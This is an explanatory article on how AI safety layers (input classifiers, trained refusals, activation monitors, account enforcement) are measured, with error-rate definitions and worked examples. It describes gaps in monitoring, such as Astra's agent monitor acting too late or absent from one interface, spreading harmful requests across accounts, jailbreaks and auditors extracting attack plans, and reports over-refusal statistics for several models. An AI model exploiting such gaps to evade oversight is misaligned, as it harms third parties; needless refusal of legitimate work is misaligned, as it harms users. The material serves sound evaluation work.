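# Measuring and Auditing the Safety Layers of AI Systems

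## What is a safety layer, and who needs figures about it?

A safety layer is the set of filters, monitors and trained refusals that keeps an AI system from delivering harmful output. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents also call these safeguards or guardrails. Some are separate programs that check what a user types or what the model writes, and others track the behaviour of whole accounts over time. Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests. The harms range from help with fraud or self-harm to help with biological weapons and breaking into computer systems.

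All of these parts make mistakes, so people who depend on a safety layer want to know how often it fails. The answer depends on which part the tester examined, what they counted as harmful and how hard they tried to get past it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example. It was the company's first model at the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the safeguards one by one. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* already lists a GPT-6.2 Astra.

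### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks Astra to turn a known flaw in some server software into a working exploit, a program that breaks in through the flaw. A security engineer might ask for this to convince her employer that the flaw is urgent, and a criminal who wants to break in might ask for it in the same words.

The system first checks the incoming text. In Astra's case, a fast classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) scans the messages and checks only whether the conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. The exploit request does, so the system sends the conversation on for closer examination. However, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, the most common arrangement blocks a suspect request before it reaches the model and returns a fixed refusal. A filter in that position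 can't take into account the model's answer, which might have been harmless or a refusal anyway, and it can't distinguish a request from the engineer from one sent by the criminal.

The next layer is the model's own trained refusal. OpenAI trained Astra not to produce content that its policies disallow, and the training included attempts to talk the model out of refusing. The model uses the whole conversation, so it can respond to a purpose that emerges only over several messages, but the conversation doesn't include what the same person asked last week from a different account. The threats OpenAI plans for include a user who spreads a harmful project over sessions, accounts and products, in steps that each look permissible. OpenAI also trained Astra to operate under a stricter setting, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this setting, the model declines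 most "dual-use" security work, meaning work that serves both attack and defence.

If the model begins to answer, further checks examine the answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers look for certain patterns in the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoner for this second check, a model that places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk categories. These checks can evaluate the actual answer, which is a large advantage over evaluating the question. But they can't tell from the text whether the user will run an exploit against her own server or a hospital's.

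A lightweight classifier goes first and a stronger one second to save computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The first classifier can therefore flag a good deal of traffic without annoying many users, and a high flag rate at that stage need not mean many refusals. Together with other optimisations, this design was about as robust as an earlier classifier of whole exchanges, and its computing overhead was lower by a factor of 5.4.

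Astra can also run commands and use other tools, and OpenAI added a monitor to catch actions that nobody asked for. The monitor examines the model's actions together with its chain of thought, the working notes that the model writes before it answers, and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs while the model is working. OpenAI also does not apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions interface for programmers. Some requests through another interface carry no lasting conversation identifier, and for those the monitor can raise an alert but cannot piece the conversation together or pause it.

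Account-level enforcement comes last. When an account's behaviour crosses certain thresholds, OpenAI may start a deeper automated review, and in some cases a manual one, which can lead to extra monitoring, stricter blocking, or a ban. This step can detect patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts at chaining exploits. But it mostly acts after the fact, and OpenAI calls it a coarse tool in a field where defenders and attackers do similar things. When another business builds a product on Astra, OpenAI can trace behaviour to one of that business's users only if the business sends an identifier.

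The engineer can also verify her identity and apply for trusted access. If OpenAI accepts her, she can use a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. On OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Anyone reporting a figure for Astra's safeguards therefore has to name the configuration it was measured on.

A figure about a safety layer also needs a date, because a good result from the day of release may no longer hold a few months later if the layer isn't maintained. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of leading models, divides safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards stop dangerous people from getting access at all, and maintenance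 safeguards keep the other two effective as attackers find new methods.

### One classifier, the model alone, the whole system

A percentage reported for a safety layer may describe a single classifier, the model with every other safeguard switched off, or the complete system as customers use it. Developers and researchers publish all three kinds of figure, and there is no general way to convert one into another.

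*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports results for 647 harmful requests given to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and to several guard classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a request is safe. Each guard flags requests that score above a threshold, which Karne set so that the guard flagged 1% of a pool of harmless requests. In the version of the test set that Gemma answered most often, the model refused 307 requests (47%) and answered the other 340 at least once in eight tries. One of the guards, Qwen3Guard, flagged 40% of the 647.

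Gemma refused 47% of the 647 requests and the guard flagged 40%, but together they would stop only about 395, or 61%, because many of the requests that the guard flagged were ones that Gemma refused anyway. The guard flagged 55% of the requests that Gemma refused and only 26% of those that Gemma answered. The combined rate therefore can't be calculated from the two separate rates without knowing how much they overlap. Another guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged 15% of the requests overall but only 4% of those that Gemma answered, so adding it to Gemma would raise the share of requests stopped from 47% to roughly 50%.

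These were test requests, not real traffic, so we can learn little about any product from the percentages. But the same arithmetic applies to products. If a vendor gives its classifier's catch rate (the share of harmful requests it blocks), a buyer still does not know how much protection the classifier will add to the model behind it.

Astra's published figures can be misread in a similar way. On OpenAI's own biology tests, which leave out the monitors and score only the model's responses, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested a configuration with safeguards switched on, and it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The lower figure probably reflects differences between the tests, not a loss of safety from the extra safeguards, since additional filters should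 only add refusals. The tests contain different requests and rest on different judgements about what deserves a refusal, and OpenAI counted safe responses while SecureBio counted refusals.

### Two ways to fail

A safety layer can fail by allowing harmful use or by blocking legitimate work. The first failure mostly hurts people outside the conversation, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers go down. The second hurts the user, who loses time or cannot finish a job. In security work, it can also hurt the people the user is trying to protect, because a flaw that the user could not demonstrate may remain unfixed.

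Developers probably hear about pointless refusals much more often than harmful answers, because customers have good reason to complain about a refusal, while someone who obtains a harmful answer has no reason to report it. The developer may not learn of a harmful answer until after it has done damage, and may never learn of it at all.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, warned that the company's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It was choosing which error to risk, as every developer must in some form. A lower classifier threshold lets less harm through but blocks more honest users, and a higher one does the reverse. The placement of the check also matters. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, blocking requests at the input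 raised the share of safe responses but significantly cut the share of requests that got a real response. Letting the model answer under a cautionary instruction, or rewriting a harmful answer afterwards, gave better results overall.

According to SecureBio results published by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio designated for refusal, compared with 17.1% for Astra. But the share of harmless requests that the system turned away rose from 1% to 4.7%. Whether biologists and the public are better off overall depends on how many requests of each kind arrive in practice and how dangerous the remaining answers are. When SecureBio assessed Sol, it noted that the risk varies considerably among answers that aren't refusals.

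OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch summary, nonetheless claims progress on both errors at once, with safer handling of harmful requests and fewer needless refusals. This is compatible with SecureBio's results because OpenAI tested the model without its surrounding safeguards, on difficult prompts from many subject areas, while SecureBio tested a safeguarded system on biology alone. In biology, OpenAI itself reports a slight rise in needless refusals.

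When only one kind of failure is measured, a system can easily improve its score by getting worse in other ways. A system that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test made up of harmful requests. In a milder case, OpenAI cautions that some of the good robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

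### Who uses the figures

To measure how much harmful output gets past the safety layer, a developer or other body engages a red team, which is a group of people or a program that tries to get such output through. A grader is the person or model that decides whether the result was harmful or a refusal, though *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals that hinder cyber defenders, used a simple program that searched for stock phrases such as "I can't help". A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method of getting past the safeguards that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each study sets its own cut-off for "most". OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

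The developer needs the results first, to decide whether to release the model. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report on the safeguards in making its recommendation, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers contributed evidence, but OpenAI set the standard and judged whether Astra met it. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, then gather the evidence, and finally show their justification to third parties who can criticise it. Writing the standard down first makes it harder for a developer to adjust it to fit the result.

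Business customers choose between models and then have to deal with the chosen model's refusals. A hospital laboratory and a games studio send very different requests, so the same system may interrupt one of them daily and the other almost never. Customers can start with public comparisons. The security company Gray Swan rates leading models on 17 criteria, and Fakti.bg reports that attacks through planted instructions succeed at rates from 2.3% for one model to 94.3% for another. That range is wide enough that even a rough measurement could change which model a customer buys.

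Insurers have been asking for months who pays when an AI system misbehaves, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed*, reported on a failure at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that raised questions still unresolved in policies for cyber losses and for technology companies' professional errors. To price such a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often failures will happen and what each will cost. A leakage rate, the share of harmful outputs that get through, helps in estimating the frequency of failures but hardly helps in estimating their cost.

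Legislators and regulators want to know whether to make rules and whether companies follow them. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits on behalf of the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the tests triggered refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but investigators still obtained usable information for an attack from every platform in under 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, cited it in calling for legislation. However, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The findings show that determined people could get through all four safety layers that spring, but they do not include a leakage rate, which a legislator would need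 in order to set a maximum.

The public has the least information about safety layers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The same article describes a paper in which Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. Developers also have good reason to withhold some details. OpenAI left some out of the public account of Astra's safeguards because attackers could use them, so readers without the internal report cannot check whether those details support the company's conclusion.

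## Which rates describe a safety layer, and why rates rather than a guarantee?

Nearly every published figure about a safety layer is a fraction, and readers can easily mistake its denominator. An invented example helps keep the different rates apart. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, each made up of a request and an answer. In 500 of them, the output would be harmful if nothing stopped it. The safety layer blocks 400 of those 500 and lets 100 through. It also blocks 200 legitimate exchanges by mistake and lets the other 999,300 through.

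| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all harmful ÷ all traffic | 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.05% |
| Catch rate | harmful blocked ÷ all harmful | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% |
| Leakage rate | harmful let through ÷ all harmful | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% |
| False refusal rate | legitimate blocked ÷ all legitimate | 200 ÷ 999,500 = 0.02% |
| Flag rate | all blocked ÷ all traffic | 600 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.06% |
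| Precision | harmful blocked ÷ all blocked | 400 ÷ 600 = 67% |

The leakage rate is one minus the catch rate. Statisticians call the catch rate "recall" or the "true positive rate", and they call the false refusal rate the "false positive rate". Papers on guard classifiers mostly use the statistical names. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, uses "false negative rate" for the share of unsafe content that a guard classifies as safe, which is the leakage rate.

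In security writing, "leakage" often means the release of private data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "privacy leakage" for cases such as a user retrieving documents he has no right to see. For a safety layer, private data is one category of harmful output, so a home address that gets through counts towards the leakage rate just as a working exploit does.

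The 200 mistaken blocks are 0.02% of the legitimate traffic and 33% of everything the layer blocked. Both figures are correct, and a vendor would naturally quote the smaller one. The operator can calculate both by reviewing the 600 blocked exchanges. The first figure also requires the number of legitimate exchanges, but nearly all traffic is legitimate, so the total is close enough. The operator can't find the catch rate or the leakage rate this way, because the 100 missed outputs are unmarked among the 999,400 exchanges that went through.

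### Why precision changes with the traffic

The layer in the example has a precision of 67%. Its maker could test it on 10,000 exchanges, half of them harmful, and report a much better figure without changing anything. With the same catch rate and the same false refusal rate, the layer would block 4,000 of the 5,000 harmful exchanges and about one of the 5,000 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 99.97%. The general formula is:

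precision = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false refusal rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a competitor offers a filter that catches 98% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate ones. On the test where half the exchanges are harmful, its precision would be 99%. On the million exchanges, it would catch 490 of the 500 harmful ones but also block 9,995 legitimate ones, so fewer than 5% of its blocks would be correct. It would block about 50 times as many legitimate exchanges as before to stop 90 more harmful outputs. That might be worthwhile if the outputs help with biological weapons, but not if they are mildly rude. It also depends on whether a flag ends the conversation or only starts a second check, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

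*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against deception. The precision of a single defence varied more than tenfold with the base rate. Even a defence that left 99.9% of benign interactions alone had a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 was an attack. Operators rarely know the base rate exactly, so the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates and stating the base rate used for each figure.

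When harmful items are rare, a few extra mistakes can also change precision a lot. In the developers' test of the guard classifier *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), only 6.5% of 945 model responses were harmful. Fifteen more false positives and one more miss lowered precision from 0.689 to 0.568, even though those fifteen were less than 2% of the harmless responses.

The catch rate and the false refusal rate don't depend on the base rate, so they are better for comparing filters. But they do depend on which harmful and legitimate requests the tester chose. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a guardrail on a small, hand-written set that includes cases built to defeat it, with the caveat that performance on real traffic is unknown. A tester who picks harmless requests that sound alarming will find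 a higher false refusal rate than ordinary users would encounter.

### The threshold and the curve it traces

A threshold applies to a score, and a tester can recover one even from a guard built from a language model that writes only a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard for Taiwan's linguistic context, uses as the score the probability that the model assigned to the first token (the first word or piece of a word) of its verdict.

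Lowering a filter's threshold raises both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A deployed filter sits at one point on this curve, called its operating point.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a safety classifier at several thresholds. They built the classifier at Apple by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the default threshold, its accuracy averaged 80.6% across nine test sets of prompts and responses.

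| False refusal rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

All four rows describe the same classifier, and each error rate means little without the other, measured at the same threshold. Someone who reads only that the classifier catches 76.9% of unsafe text will imagine a far better product than one that catches 13.8%, and someone who reads only that it wrongly blocks 1% of safe text won't suspect that it misses most unsafe text.

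The choice of threshold can change which method performs better. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, but at a false refusal rate of 1%, Chegini and colleagues' classifier caught 40.0% of harmful inputs without reasoning, almost three times as many as with it. Reasoning tended to push the scores towards zero or one, so the wrong verdicts looked as confident as the right ones. In one case, Llama 3 8B without the fine-tuning first gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. No threshold can separate such an input from a harmful one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a guard that reasons about images and text. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate was limited to 1%.

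Some researchers now report catch rates at fixed, low false refusal rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies how to detect instructions that attackers plant in a model's input, uses 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are benign and a safeguard that blocks too many of them becomes unusable. This is a clear improvement on a single average, but 1% is still far too high for a service like the one in the example. It would mean about 10,000 mistaken blocks instead of 200. A buyer with so little harmful traffic needs to know the catch rate at a false refusal rate of perhaps 0.02%, and measuring a rate that low requires many thousands of harmless requests.

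A model's own trained refusals have no threshold to adjust, so they give a single point rather than a curve. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared refusals with monitors that read the model's activations. As they point out, "any monitor catches more by flagging more", so a higher catch rate alone would not show that a monitor was better at recognising harm. They therefore set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. At this matched rate, the monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts and the models' refusals caught 32%. Part of the difference came from refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching program had missed.

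The area under the curve is a common summary of the whole curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing research prototypes, but it doesn't show what a customer will experience at the threshold in use.

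Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that a false positive rate can rise sharply while the area under the curve barely changes. They studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version, as in a routine release, and left the probe and its threshold unchanged. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the curve never moved by more than 0.0058, because the update shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together and barely changed their order. On the million exchanges, a shift of that size would raise mistaken blocks from about 10,000 to about 151,000, and a team that monitored only the area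 would not notice. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase.

Even when a paper gives the error rates at a threshold, they may be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined 21 configurations of text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The published software had estimated the error rates by interpolating between points on the curve instead of counting actual decisions. For one configuration, it gave a false positive rate of 50%, but a direct count found 23 false positives in 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. Applying the threshold to every item and counting the errors avoids this problem.

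### What accuracy and F1 conceal

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example, the safety layer makes 300 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.97%. Removing it would leave 500 mistakes and an accuracy of 99.95%. The competitor's filter, which catches 490 of the 500 harmful outputs, would have an accuracy of only 99.0%, lower than having no filter. When harm is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how seldom the filter interferes.

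Accuracy is misleading in a different way on test sets with a lot of harmful material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gave ten guard models 935 harmful prompts and 510 benign ones. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 65% on this set. The lowest-scoring model had an accuracy of 38.0%, but that number alone doesn't show whether it blocked too much or too little. The separate rates show that the LlamaGuard models in the test blocked too little. They passed 97–99% of the benign prompts but detected only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones.

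Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*TRACE* treats a high F1 as a sign that a guard blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. This is partly right, because F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, but very different filters can have the same F1. The layer in the example has an F1 of 0.73. A more lenient layer that caught only 320 of the 500 harmful outputs and blocked 60 legitimate exchanges would have the same F1, but its leakage rate would be 36% instead of 20%. F1 also depends on the base rate, because precision does. On the half-harmful test set, the original layer's F1 would rise to 0.89.

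*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, reports its developers' test of their own guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard. Its F1 was within one point of that of the strongest competitor, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on both prompts and responses. But on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it flagged 9.8%, less than half as many as Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B did. A customer choosing by F1 would have considered the two guards about equal. The vendor had an obvious interest in this result, so an outside test would be welcome, but F1 can miss this kind of difference whichever guard is better.

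*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* recommends reporting precision and recall separately because false positives and false negatives have different consequences. F1 gives both errors equal weight, which few operators would choose.

### Three medical filters at three operating points

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for several guard classifiers in medicine, where many legitimate questions concern poisons and overdoses. Their benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 harmful queries in ten categories of equal size, including covert poisoning and drug interactions meant to kill. Language models drafted candidate queries, and experts with a medical background discarded or rewrote them. For legitimate queries, the researchers used 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Each guard classifier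 received only the query and either blocked it or passed it to a model.

The first two columns of figures below are results from the paper's appendix. The last two apply those results to the invented service's 500 harmful and 999,500 legitimate exchanges, treating "over 98%" as 98%.

| Guard classifier | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
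| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | over 98% | 6.4% | about 64,000 | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | over 98% | 1.3% | about 13,000 | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46% | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 19% |

The projection is only arithmetic, since exam questions don't resemble the traffic of a general service. Still, it shows that a catch rate above 98% would be of little use to an operator who couldn't tolerate tens of thousands of mistaken blocks. The filter with the worst catch rate may be the only one that operator could use.

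The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A table in the main text adds a fourth guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, and gives false refusal rates of 7.4% for Llama Guard, 5.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.2% for OpenAI's service. It lists ShieldGemma's catch rate as 98.5%, but the count beside it is 1,044 out of 1,100, which is 94.9%. ShieldGemma wrongly blocks about a fifth as many legitimate questions as Llama Guard according to the appendix, but about 70% as many according to the main text. In both versions, OpenAI's service catches far less and rarely blocks a legitimate question, so that contrast is safer to rely on.

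The design also has limits. The researchers tested each filter at only one setting. ShieldGemma, for example, blocked a query when it put the probability that the query was unsafe above 0.5. Each result is therefore one point on that filter's trade-off curve, and a different threshold might have brought the filters' results closer together. Exam questions may also be easier to recognise as harmless than what a doctor would type. One legitimate question that Llama Guard blocked was about drugs for breathing distress in dying patients. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a diagnostic stress test and warn against using it to certify a system.

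They also measured a loss of helpfulness that neither error rate reflects. When they put Llama Guard in front of the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of unsafe responses to the harmful queries fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for responses that were both safe and helpful fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because a standard refusal replaced the model's advice. Each refusal counts as a success in the catch rate, even though someone who asks about a lethal dose may badly need that advice.

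### Could a filter be perfect?

All of these filters make mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from Santa Clara University, proves that nobody can guarantee, in general, that a system will never produce certain outputs. This matters to buyers who hope a better filter could avoid mistakes entirely, and to legislators who might want to require such a guarantee.

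The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string of characters, that the guard is computable (a program that always finishes and returns a verdict), and that the policy forbids a fixed set of strings and permits all others. Under these assumptions, a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for any string, whether the policy forbids it. If no such algorithm exists, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings, so one that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

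If a deciding algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular string. She can run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces that string, which must happen eventually because the model can produce every string. She then gives the prompt and the string to the guard, and its verdict is the answer. A perfect guard would therefore supply the deciding algorithm, so no perfect guard can exist where there is no such algorithm. In that case every guard makes infinitely many errors, because if the number were finite, a programmer could make the guard perfect by listing the errors and adding the corrections.

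Such policies exist, at least in idealised form. One forbids every program that would carry out a harmful action and permits all others. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. We can turn any program into a new one that first runs the original silently and, if it stops, deletes a hospital's records. The new program is harmful exactly when the original stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for a policy against false statements of arithmetic and for one against messages that lead an idealised recipient to do harm. This recipient follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues note that the result is not a theorem about persuading real people.

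The result applies less strongly to actual products than its title might suggest, because real systems limit the length of their outputs. The forbidden outputs up to a given length form a finite list, so a program could in principle check against it, although for these policies no general method can produce the right program from the length limit.

More importantly, the theorem is about the number of strings, not how often they occur, so it sets no lower bound on the average error. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple construction. They start with a finite collection of outputs large enough to cover almost everything the service will ever produce. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this collection and blocks everything else lets no forbidden output through. It wrongly blocks only permitted outputs from outside the collection, and enlarging the collection can make those arbitrarily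 rare. The construction doesn't provide a way to sort the collection, but it shows that a leakage rate of zero and a tiny false refusal rate are compatible with the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't make the 20% leakage in the example unavoidable. It rules out a blanket guarantee, but the practical reason for using rates is mostly that testers keep finding errors.

A low average error rate is also less reassuring when someone is searching for the cases where the guard fails. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected damage per use of α × σ × λ, where α is the share of uses that come from adversaries, σ is the probability that an adversary gets a forbidden output, and λ is the least damage each such output does. The bound holds however well the guard performs on average. With invented numbers, if 10 of the million exchanges come from adversaries, a fifth of those succeed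 and each success costs $1 million, the total expected damage is at least $2 million, although the two successes would hardly change the service's average error rate.

They conclude that a rule against outputs with a certain meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate, under a stated distribution of use and against a stated adversary. The rule should also say who reviews the cases the system gets wrong. For the invented service, such a requirement might allow at most 20% leakage and 0.02% false refusals, both measured at the same threshold on its ordinary traffic. It would need a separate limit for leakage to attackers that specifies their skill and how much time they have. A test can show whether a company has met or broken a requirement in this form, unlike one that says "never".

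A safety layer can still enforce some rules exactly. A program can check perfectly whether a text contains any phrase from a fixed list, though it will miss the same idea expressed in other words. If every program a model writes is certain to finish within a known number of steps, a guard can run each one in isolation and see whether it does anything harmful.

A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, if it observes each of an agent's actions before the action takes effect and can stop any of them. It doesn't need to predict what the agent will do, because it only compares the next action with a list of banned actions. The conditions for this are strict, and OpenAI's monitor for Astra doesn't meet them because it can intervene too late. The theorem still applies when the harm is in text that the system delivers,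 such as instructions for making a poison, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivery, which is the same problem that the guard had.

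## How often are legitimate requests refused?

Measuring false refusals requires a set of legitimate requests. Researchers write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, developers keep their own test sets, and operators can look at real traffic. The measured refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are used. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one pair of filters against chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary conversations, but wrongly blocked 26% of a set of difficult chemistry questions.

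### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Few everyday requests are close to the line between harmless and harmful, so a random sample produces few refusals to study. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use an ambiguous word in its innocent sense ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others involve violence in a video game, or ask for the private details of a fictional character. The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. The researchers made these by changing a few words of the safe prompts, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person.

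Three of the researchers labelled the models' answers by hand, with two labels for each prompt, and the labels matched at least 93.8% of the time for every model. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Without the system prompt it refused 14%, and Meta dropped the prompt after an early version of this result and other criticism. Röttger and colleagues think the models had become oversensitive to particular words. For example, Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, although it mostly recognised that such questions were about games.

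By 2024, XSTest had become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts properly, and introduces a much larger, automatically generated set. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, then rewrote each into five prompts meant to be harmless but still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they voted a prompt unsafe, another model answered it, and the prompt was kept if the voting models judged the answer safe. The final set has 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, plus 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

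The labels are the weak point of this method. When Cui and colleagues checked the vote against expert labels, they found that it had classified 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Harmful prompts were a small minority before the vote, and in the researchers' worked example they make up about 1.8% of the final set, which would be roughly 1,450 of the 80,000 prompts. A model that rightly refuses one of these is counted as refusing a safe prompt. The proportion is probably higher among the hard prompts, which were selected because at least three leading models had refused them, since models are more likely to refuse a prompt that really is harmful.

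Because of this selection, the hard prompts are better for comparing models than for predicting how often ordinary users will be refused. Across 32 models, refusal rates on harmful and safe prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, so most models achieved safety largely by refusing more prompts of both kinds.

XSTest can still detect when safety training has made a model refuse safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political persuasion. The average share of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

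The same researchers built pairs of political prompts that share a subject but differ in intent, so that the model should refuse one and answer the other. Adding such pairs to the training lowered false refusals on new pairs from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell only from 92% to 88%. Pairs are a harder test than a list of alarming words, because a model can't pass by avoiding the subject. But someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and that depends on the product, so a civics tutor and a campaign consultant's assistant would need different pairs.

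### The developer's own test set

Developers also publish false refusal rates in the safety documents that accompany their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a test using requests on sensitive subjects that the model should still answer. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. The figures below are the share of these requests that each model refused, first through the interface for programmers (the API) and then in the consumer product, Claude.ai.

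| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

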